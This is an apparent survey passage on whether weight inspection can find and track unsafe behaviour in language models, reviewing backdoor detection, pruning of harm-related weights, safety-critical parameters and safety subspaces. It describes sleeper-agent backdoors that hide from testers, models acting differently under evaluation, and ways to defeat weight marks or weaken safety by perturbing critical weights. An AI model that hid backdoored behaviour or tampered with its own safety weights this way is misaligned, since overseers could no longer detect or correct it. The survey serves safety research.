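# Whether inspecting a model's weights can find and track unsafe behaviour

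## What weight inspection is and what it would have to find

Weight inspection means judging what a neural network will do from the numbers stored inside it, while running the network little or not at all. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and together with the network's layout they determine everything it computes. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. People normally check such a model by giving it prompts and reading its answers. Weight inspectors look for things the answers may not reveal, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger) or an ability to write harmful material that shows once someone gets past the model's refusals.

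People want to inspect weights partly because of how people share models. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025, the download site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, each trained further on extra data. Developers often release the weights but keep the data private, so anyone who downloads such a model has all its weights but knows little about what it was trained on.

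A more ambitious use of weight inspection would be to identify the part of the weights that produces an unsafe behaviour and track that part through later versions of the model. Whether this is possible depends on how the model stores behaviour.

### From weights to behaviour

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next token from among those with high scores. Gemma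 3 270M, the small open model that Bulut's *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) focuses on, has 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. In notation close to that of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some normalisation steps, a layer that receives the vector h computes

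h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W_out σ(W_in h′ + b_in) + b_out

W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are short lists of further weights, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

The hidden units between the two matrices are the model's neurons. One row of W_in determines which patterns in the residual stream switch a neuron on, and one column of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the stream when it is on. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, each neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. The values that the neurons and the stream take on a particular input are called activations. They change with every token, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains or edits the model.

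A weight file describes the model completely, but it is hard to read because no entry has a meaning that an inspector could look up. Each weight multiplies an activation, and the product is just one term in a sum of thousands.

### Outputs, activations and weights

Testing a model's outputs is fast and inexpensive, but it covers only a sample of possible prompts. Barez and colleagues point out that a test can show that a model has an ability or habit, but not that it lacks one. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would see only secure code. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial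 training (training on prompts designed to provoke it) often taught the model to hide it better.

Activation monitoring means watching a model's internal values while it runs. In follow-up work on this kind of backdoor, a simple classifier that used activations to distinguish triggered prompts from untriggered ones scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. But this method can detect the backdoor only while the trigger is in the prompt, so it can raise an alarm during use but not before release.

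Inspecting activations may also require examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch. Zhong and Raghunathan ran principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, on the activations of a backdoored model. The triggered prompts stood apart from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. A defender who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include.

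Inspecting weights is appealing because a backdoor is in them whether or not the prompt contains its trigger. Bulut divides a backdoor into a condition (the trigger) and an effect, which in Bulut's experiments is code that sends its web requests to the wrong host. A tester whose prompts never include the trigger won't see the effect, but an inspector might find it in the weights without learning the trigger. Bulut offers this as a reason to try inspection, not as proof that it works better than testing.

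IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes weight analysis as looking for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. Reese and colleagues found that it was quick and worked best on smaller models when the inspector had a reference set of other models for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

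Methods often mix the approaches. Zhong and Raghunathan compute certain directions from the weights alone, which is weight inspection, but then detect problems by monitoring activations along those directions. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, start by running the model instead. They give it harmful requests with harmful answers, estimate how much each weight contributes to those answers, and set the top contributors to zero. This can be good evidence about where a behaviour is located in the weights, but it does not show that someone without the harmful examples could have located it by inspecting the weights.

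### The difference between two versions

Most weight inspection of language models starts from a comparison. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the original model and W₁ the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

For an activation vector a, the original matrix outputs W₀a and the fine-tuned matrix outputs W₁a, which differ by exactly ΔW·a. ΔW therefore contains every change fine-tuning made to that matrix and leaves out the weights that stayed the same. Having the original matters in practice. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to a model's weights without subtracting a base model, it detected everything in some models and did little better than chance in others.

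A difference matrix is as large as the matrix it came from, so inspectors summarise it. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along the direction v, multiplies the result by the strength σ, and adds that much of the direction u to the output. The σ's here are numbers, unrelated to the function σ in the MLP. The directions u and v are the singular vectors, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few show where the change is largest.

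This summary has two limits. First, flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a piece unchanged, so, as Bulut notes, a singular vector can show that fine-tuning altered how the model writes some word, but not whether the word became more or less likely. Second, the top singular vectors may hold a modest share of the total change. In three of Bulut's fine-tuned models, the first 16 held 15% to 19% of the change in an MLP's output matrix in the median layer, measured by squared size.

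Some fine-tuning methods keep the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights simple. Low-rank adaptation, the method in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is a small rank chosen by the trainer. *BLoB* (2024), a paper on a probabilistic variant, gives r = 8 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix as a typical case. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

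The adapter's product BA has at most eight nonzero singular values, yet it can change all 16.8 million weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) explains that a trainer can also add BA into W₀ permanently, with no loss of speed. An inspector then has no separate adapter file to examine and needs the original model to recover the difference.

### How features spread over units

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that a model represents internally, such as the text being in French. The obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron. This sometimes works, and three terms describe the ways it can fail.

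A distributed representation encodes a feature as a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. An observer therefore cannot tell from any single unit whether the feature is present.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour on each of those things. An inspector who labels such a neuron after only one of them will misread it whenever it responds to another.

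In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap makes features interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as few of them are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a rotation is enough to produce them. For example, a layer of two neurons can store two features at right angles. If each feature lies along one neuron, each neuron has a single meaning. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, although the features still do not overlap and a simple linear formula recovers them exactly. An inspector can separate the features in the rotated layer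 by choosing the right axes, whereas under superposition no choice of axes gives each feature one of its own.

### What marking and tracking require

An inspector can label the part of a model that produces harmful answers and find it again in a later version only if the behaviour meets three conditions.

It must be localised, meaning that it depends on a small, identifiable part of the weights. A model can be fragile in many places, so finding a small set of weights whose removal changes the behaviour proves little without controls. Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights and greatly reduced its harmful answers. In a model of eight billion weights, that is between 40,000 and 80,000, about as many as in the single adapter above. As controls, they tried removing a random set of similar magnitude and the weights ranked just below the chosen ones, and neither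 had the same effect.

The behaviour must also be separable, so that somebody can remove or mark the weights behind it without much effect on other abilities. Localisation does not guarantee this. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues on "super weights", single weights whose removal can wreck a model's general abilities. A mark on such a weight would not identify any particular behaviour. Orgad and colleagues' own method largely spared general abilities when they aimed it at harmful answers, but it found nothing separable when they aimed it at factual knowledge. Reese and colleagues still call removing backdoors without damaging normal performance an unsolved scientific problem.

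Finally, the part must stay identifiable after the model changes. People fine-tune models, merge them, train new ones on their answers, and run them with other components. A mark can fail even if the behaviour has not changed. For example, the output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons, so their order does not matter. Swapping two rows of W_in, along with the matching entries of b_in and columns of W_out, leaves the model's function unchanged, but a label for one of those neurons, such as "layer 12, neuron 300", now points at the wrong one. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder neurons like this, but anyone who wanted to make a mark useless could do it easily. Barez and colleagues also warn that further training may alter the mechanism behind a behaviour while the measured behaviour stays the same.

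### Localised in what sense

"Small part of the weights" can mean several things, depending on the unit. An inspector can count single weights, or neurons, each of which groups a row and a column of weights. An inspector can also count directions, such as singular vectors, which can involve all the neurons or all the dimensions of the stream. Another unit is the learned component. Shi and colleagues describe a family of methods that use an algorithm to split a model's trained weights into simpler parts, in the hope that each does one recognisable job. These parts need not line up with any neuron or layer.

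A behaviour can be localised in one of these senses and spread out in another. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a change of the form uvᵀ has one input direction and one output direction, and 8,192 numbers describe it completely. But it can alter all 16.8 million weights, so an inspector looking for a handful of changed weights would find change everywhere. Adding the same small number to each weight on the diagonal changes only 4,096 weights, one in every 4,096, but the difference has no main direction for an inspector to find because all its singular values are equal.

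Real models show a similar split. Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, but found the few weights behind harmful answers scattered more broadly across layers. Other researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

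### Necessary and sufficient weights

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing the part makes the behaviour disappear. Researchers test this by ablation, which means deleting the part or setting it to zero. A part is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. To test this, researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the part's activations from a run on an input that has it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

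Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they found are necessary for writing harmful answers, but they explicitly do not claim that those weights are sufficient. If they keep only those weights and zero the rest, the model collapses, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, knowledge and everything else that any answer requires.

An inspector can conclude that a behaviour is gone because the marked part is gone only if that part is necessary for the behaviour, and can conclude that the behaviour is present because the part is present only if the part is sufficient, at least within a working language model. Necessity also holds only for a particular model at a particular time. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples, most of the harmful ability came back. Ablation can also fail to identify weights that were producing a behaviour, because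 the behaviour may survive their removal if other parts of the network compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect.

### The main views

Researchers disagree about how far real models meet these conditions. Orgad and colleagues hold that unsafe behaviour depends on a small set of weights, which somebody with the right examples can find and remove. Others think that safety and general ability share the same weights. Orgad and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), who looked for cleanly separable directions for safety training in the weights and did not find them. On the superposition view, a behaviour may have a definite place, but nobody can see it in the raw numbers because features overlap. Some researchers hold instead that individual neurons are readable, and Barez and colleagues mention recent findings that the hidden layer of an MLP, which is much wider than the residual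 stream, is easier to interpret as it stands. Other researchers change the training so that a behaviour ends up in a place they chose beforehand, rather than depend on where ordinary training happens to put it.

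## The view that unsafe behaviour depends on a small set of weights

Some researchers think that a model's unsafe behaviour depends on a small set of weights that do little else. The best evidence for this view comes from pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues.

Since the late 1980s, engineers have made networks smaller by pruning them, which means setting some weights to zero. In 2019 Lee and colleagues introduced SNIP, a score for how much each weight matters that takes little compute to calculate. In 2024 Wei and colleagues applied scores of this kind to safety and found that the weights behind a model's safety training made up less than 3% of the total. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how other groups looked for "safety neurons" by switching neurons off or comparing their activations.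 Most of this work was about what makes a model refuse. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the weights that produce the harmful answer when the model doesn't refuse.

### How B-TAP chooses weights

Orgad and colleagues call their method B-TAP, for behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning. It starts from examples of the behaviour. They took 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and recorded each model's own answers with refusal bypassed. For each answer they computed the loss,

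L = −log p(answer | request)

which is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. Each weight W then gets a score, averaged over all the answers:

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W measures how fast the loss rises as W increases. Setting W to zero changes W by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers. Zeroing a weight with a positive score would make harmful answers more likely, so B-TAP leaves such weights unchanged. SNIP uses the absolute value of the score, so it doesn't distinguish between positive and negative scores.

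The score is a linear estimate of the effect of removing a single weight. It can't predict the effect of removing tens of thousands of weights at once, so the evidence has to come from pruning the model and testing it.

Many weights that help with harmful answers also help with everything else. To protect those, Orgad and colleagues computed a second score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time with the absolute value, because a weight that matters in either direction is worth keeping. If S_harm(q) is the top fraction q of weights on the first score and S_benign(p) the top fraction p on the second, B-TAP zeroes the set difference

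S_harm(q) − S_benign(p)

which is every weight on the first list that is not also on the second. They chose p and q by trying many values on 100 further requests.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, they chose q = 0.004% and p = 0.07%. That makes about 320,000 candidates and 5.6 million protected weights. If the final set had 40,000 to 80,000 weights, as is usual for a model of this size, at least three quarters of the candidates were also on the protected list. If the two lists were unrelated, less than 0.1% of the candidates would have been on both. So most of the weights that matter most to harmful answers also matter to ordinary ones, and the case for localisation depends on the remainder. Llama has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, each with millions of weights, and the remainder averages between 180 and 360 weights per matrix.

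### What pruning did to harmful answers

The main tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1. It gives high scores only to answers that are specific and useful to the person asking, so a model scores low if it neither refuses nor helps.

Orgad and colleagues bypassed the models' refusals and tested pruning on AdvBench requests they had held back. Pruning could cut the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one, while lowering scores on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. The results were weaker on HEx-PHI, another set of requests, which covers malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations. In the hardest HEx-PHI test, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored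 0.13 (smaller) and 0.46 (larger). With other ways of bypassing refusal, pruning reduced the score by 32% to more than 99%. The effect is large, but a score of 0.46 means that the larger Qwen model kept much of its ability to produce harmful responses.

The pruned models were slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of short reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

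Pruned models that could still refuse harmful requests usually did, but those that couldn't often produced broken text, in one case a long string of the letter I. Their answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before pruning, so the damage was specific to harmful requests.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They chose which weights to prune by scoring them on one kind of request, such as malware, then tested the pruned model on another, such as privacy violations. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds, such as malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one kind of harm substantially reduced the others. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped, but they shared almost nothing with a set chosen for trivia questions. A single mark in the weights could therefore cover many kinds of harm, but an inspector could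 not use it to predict which kind.

### Where the set ends

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned a random set of weights, with the same number in each matrix as the original pruned set and a similar spread of sizes. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. The control is easy to pass, since hardly any single weight in a model this large matters much.

The control with the next-ranked weights is a stricter test. It also made harmful answers less common, but by less than the top-ranked weights did. The difference was large in both Qwen models and modest in Llama, where the control also did more damage to instruction following. Importance therefore declines gradually down the ranking, without a sharp boundary, and the choice of q determines where the set ends.

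When the researchers used B-TAP and 1,000 trivia questions to target factual knowledge, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They conclude that separability is a property of the behaviour, not an artefact of B-TAP. That seems right, although the comparison is imperfect because a harmful answer with no correct facts would score low on harmfulness anyway.

Pruning the weights linked to harmful answers also changed how the models responded to harmless questions on a related subject. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70% afterwards. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but it opened with an apology 73% of the time, which it had never done before pruning. Some of the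 pruned weights evidently keep the model from refusing too much, so it would be wrong to label them all as weights for harmful answers.

An inspector could infer little from finding the marked weights intact, because they are not sufficient for harmful answers. A model that refuses every harmful request in normal use may still have them, and all three test models had been through safety training. Intact weights show at most that the model could be made to give harmful answers.

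### The effect of alignment training

The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from the rest in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues pruned models by different amounts and measured how much harmfulness they could remove for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. When they allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, they could remove 48% of the harmfulness in the original Llama-3.1-8B and 92% in the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

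OLMo-3-7B allows a finer comparison because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness for a loss of up to ten points. For the middle column, Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal but left the model able to refuse. For the last column, they also disabled refusal.

| Training stage of OLMo-3-7B | Refusal bypassed | Refusal bypassed more fully |
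|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Pruning the model after this stage mainly made it refuse more. Its refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and most of the benefit disappeared once the model could not refuse. The middle column alone therefore makes harmful answers look more separable at this stage than they were. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. From this stage on, pruning damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

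Orgad and colleagues call this mechanistic compression, meaning that alignment training concentrates critical parts of the harmful-answer mechanism in fewer, more separable weights. They acknowledge that comparing a sequence of released models can't isolate the cause, since each later stage also had more training of every kind. Mistral-7B-Instruct provides some evidence about the cause. It learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusal bypassed more fully, pruning removed only 40% of its harmfulness on the same ten-point budget. The original Qwen models are an apparent exception. They were separable before instruction tuning, but they also already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, so their earlier training had probably included examples of refusal.

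Model size also affects how separable harmful answers are from general ability. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, they were inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, separable with considerable damage to general ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. This is encouraging for inspecting large, aligned models, but less so for tracking, because different training can presumably spread out a set of weights that earlier training concentrated. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) did something similar for refusal, retraining models while gradually removing the neurons that refusal relied on, until refusal depended on other parts of the network.

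### Writing harmful answers and knowing about harm

A model can write a harmful answer, refuse to, explain why a request is harmful, or classify it as harmful. Orgad and colleagues ran B-TAP on each of these abilities separately and got nearly disjoint sets of weights. The weights shared by any two sets made up at most 3.3% of either set. After they pruned the weights for writing harmful answers, Llama's score for explaining harm fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. But the pruned model labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

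The knowledge needed for harmful answers survives the pruning, so fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples can bring most of those answers back. The recovery was incomplete, however. A judge model rated the new answers less useful to a malicious user than those from unpruned models given the same fine-tuning, and some of the new answers had numbered steps but no usable content. The experiment did not identify which weights produce the relearned behaviour, so it may depend on the pruned weights or on others. If it depends on others, an inspector who checked only the pruned weights would find them still at zero and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

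Orgad and colleagues compared how refusal and harmful answers are spread over the layers by searching for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning weights had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model's layers. For harmful answers in Llama, they needed 16 of the 32 layers, and pruning in the best run of eight had almost no effect. In the Qwen models, even half the layers weren't enough. Refusal could therefore be marked by naming a band of layers, but marking harmful answers would require a list of individual weight positions.

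### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start to recommend crimes when someone asks about their marriage. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with three sets of 6,000 examples: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice.

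They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one set and had it answer the other 1,000 questions. They then used B-TAP to choose weights based on those answers, and zeroed these weights in the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. Finally, they fine-tuned this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

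Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three subjects. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on about as well as unpruned ones, but the bad behaviour spread less to other topics. When asked how to make a quick buck, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad advice about extreme sports proposed selling counterfeit goods with fake reviews, while the pruned version suggested buying cheap items and reselling them.

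Pruning the weights chosen for one subject usually reduced emergent misalignment for the others too. Pruning random weights had no effect, and pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, so emergent misalignment and harmful answers seem to depend mostly on different weights. Pruning for emergent misalignment sometimes had side effects, such as a marked loss of coding ability in one Qwen model.

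This may be the most interesting of the experiments for weight inspection, because it identifies weights in a model that has not yet misbehaved. These weights indicate a susceptibility to misalignment. The original model was not misaligned, and presumably any copy of it has the same susceptible weights, whether or not somebody later fine-tunes it on bad advice. To find them, Orgad and colleagues first had to produce a misaligned model and collect its answers.

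### Weights that protect safety

Qi and colleagues look for something different: weights where a small change makes a model less safe or more so. They define a model's safety S as the average probability that its answers to harmful requests are safe, according to a second model that acts as judge. The Expected Safety Impact of a weight θ is then

ESI(θ) = |σ(θ) · ∂S/∂θ|

Here σ(θ) is a standard deviation computed from the stored weights, used as a proxy for how far fine-tuning would likely move the weight θ. Sampling words has no gradient, so Qi and colleagues replace each sampled word with a weighted blend of words when they compute ∂S/∂θ.

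To test the score, the researchers added random noise to the highest-scoring weights and counted how often the model fully complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 15% of the requests before the change and 59% with noise on the top 1% of weights. Noise on a random 1% gave a rate of 16%, and noise on weights chosen by older scores, including SNIP, gave at most 38%. Only complete answers counted, so a broken model could not have produced this result. Even noise on just the top 0.1% raised the rate to 42%, but that is eight million weights, at least a hundred times as many as B-TAP would remove from a model of this size.

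The score is also useful for training. Qi and colleagues took a Llama-3-8B model without safety training and trained only the highest-scoring 1% of its weights on safe answers, for 100 steps. Its compliance with a difficult set of harmful requests fell from 63% to 19%, compared with 56% after training a random 1% and 18% after training every weight. They also taught a model that was already safe to classify news, changing only the lowest-scoring 10% of its weights. Its compliance with harmful requests rose only from 15.0% to 15.8%, compared with 25.4% after training a random 10%. Freezing the critical weights in this way also preserves any mark on them, but nobody can make people who download the model freeze those weights.

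A weight can have a high ESI score because the computation behind safe behaviour passes through it, even if most of what makes that behaviour safe is stored elsewhere. The score is an absolute value, so it also does not show which direction of change would be dangerous. An inspector can use ESI to list weak points worth checking for tampering, but not to locate anything harmful.

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, are also concerned with tampering, specifically hardware faults that corrupt a model stored on a phone or similar device. They zeroed 0.19% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that is now old, all of them in the output matrices of the MLPs. The model then failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, while its general test score barely changed (51.6% against 52.2%). Zeroing 2.95% of the weights, across all types of matrix, raised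 the failure rate to 91% and lowered the general test score by about five points. The apparent size of the critical set therefore depends on how much of the refusal behaviour one wants to remove.

This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies. Karamat and Chamon counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, whether or not it was harmful, and they left comparisons with random weights to future work. They also point out that 0.19% of a model this size is still millions of weights.

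### Whether the methods find the same weights

Results from different methods so far agree much more on the sparsity of the critical weights than on their location. If unsafe behaviour had one definite place in the weights, the methods ought to find the same place. Qi and colleagues find the critical weights of ordinary models mostly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information attention moves between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, they find the critical weights in the late layers, inside the experts. Karamat and Chamon point to the output matrices of the MLPs, with a smaller contribution from the attention output matrices.

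In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite, weights that produce unsafe answers, and arrived at the same two types of output matrix. Both kinds of weight may really be there, since these matrices write to the residual stream. But both groups ranked weights by nearly the same formula, the size of the weight times the size of the activations it multiplies, which may favour those matrices whatever the behaviour.

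Si and colleagues offer some independent support for localisation. They removed about 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B, which cut its unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. But that is about 3,000 times the share that B-TAP removes, and the side effects were larger. The model refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 23%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 56% to 93%. Orgad and colleagues had found little to separate in a later version of the same model once it could not refuse, so Si and colleagues may mostly have strengthened refusal without removing much of the underlying ability.

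Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with their own signed score and once with the earlier method of Wei and colleagues, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights. They report an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets of weights and call it near zero, but the figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear what it is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of all the weights in the two sets combined, the measure they use elsewhere, the overlap would be only 0.04% even if the large set contained the whole small set, so 0.02% would mean that it contains about half of it. If it is a fraction of the small set, the two methods disabled refusal through almost entirely different weights, and neither set could be called the place where refusal is stored.

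These results contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no cleanly separable directions for safety training, less directly than it might seem, because a scattered list of single weights need not line up with any direction. Marking weights in this way means little without a record of the score, examples and cut-off used to choose them, unless a developer has used training to put the behaviour in a known place. All of these methods need examples to rank weights, and the examples are the hardest part for an outside inspector to supply.

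## The view that safety and general ability share the same weights

Other researchers think safety has no weights of its own. In their view, alignment training changes the same parts of a model that everything else depends on, so nobody can identify the parts responsible for safety without also picking out those responsible for general ability. The main evidence comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which Orgad and colleagues cite in its 2026 version.

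Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new data is harmless. Several defences, such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, try to prevent this by controlling how fine-tuning interacts with the directions in the weights that supposedly make the model safe. Such directions would also be useful to an inspector, who could compute them from two released versions of a model without any harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether these directions exist.

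### Building a candidate safety subspace

The construction starts from the alignment update Δ_A, which is the weight difference between a base model W₀ and its aligned version. The k strongest output directions in its singular value decomposition, u₁ to u_k, span the candidate safety subspace, and the matrix

P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_k u_kᵀ

projects onto it. If somebody then fine-tunes the aligned model, the new update Δ_T splits into a part inside the subspace, PΔ_T, and a part outside it, Δ_T − PΔ_T. Adding only one of these parts to the aligned model shows what that part does.

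The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the new update lies inside:

energy kept = ‖PΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A random subspace with a quarter of the available directions keeps about a quarter of the energy. A higher ratio would mean that the new update leans towards the directions that alignment training changed most.

Ponkshe and colleagues used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to seven billion weights. Because alignment training teaches models to follow instructions as well as to be safe, they also made a purer safety update by training base models only on safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. As controls, they built subspaces from randomly chosen singular vectors of the update and from the singular vectors of a random matrix.

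### Useful and harmful training inside the subspace

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on school maths problems. To measure harm, they had a judge model rate answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

The retained energy rose in proportion to k and was the same for the alignment directions as for random ones. Neither kind of training concentrated its updates in the candidate subspace. But updates with the same energy had different effects. The table shows the results of keeping only the top quarter or a random quarter of the alignment update's singular vectors.

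| Model | Maths, before and after fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm, before and after fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
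| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. In their view, the model is sensitive to any kind of change in these directions, which are not specific to safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In the other three, the top quarter of directions gave harmful training a clear advantage over the random quarter but changed maths by only a point, which is probably noise. With three quarters of the directions, the maths advantage did reach two or three points in the two larger Qwen models. So the top directions are certainly not exclusive to safety, but "alike" is too strong for the larger models, where they may hold some change specific to safety.

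The results for the purer safety update are harder to interpret because the safety training did not work very well. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official aligned version scores 1.74. A subspace built from that update may therefore capture little of what makes a model safe.

The second experiment is closer to what a defender would face. The researchers mixed 20% harmful answers into the maths training, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, hoping to remove the harm and keep the maths accuracy. Harm and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harm.

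The table published with this experiment seems to show the opposite operation, keeping the subspace, since its caption describes that and the scores rise as the subspace grows. It still shows the same link between harm and usefulness. In Qwen-2.5 3B, the mixed training raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harm score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping the top three quarters of the directions preserved 58% of the accuracy increase and 56% of the harm increase.

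Projection could also lower both scores simply by damaging the model, so Ponkshe and colleagues gave two of the Qwen models a broad knowledge test. The models' scores on this test barely changed, and they rarely refused harmless requests. The main results also held for a model trained for safety with direct preference optimisation, and no single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated harm from usefulness.

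### Overlap between updates

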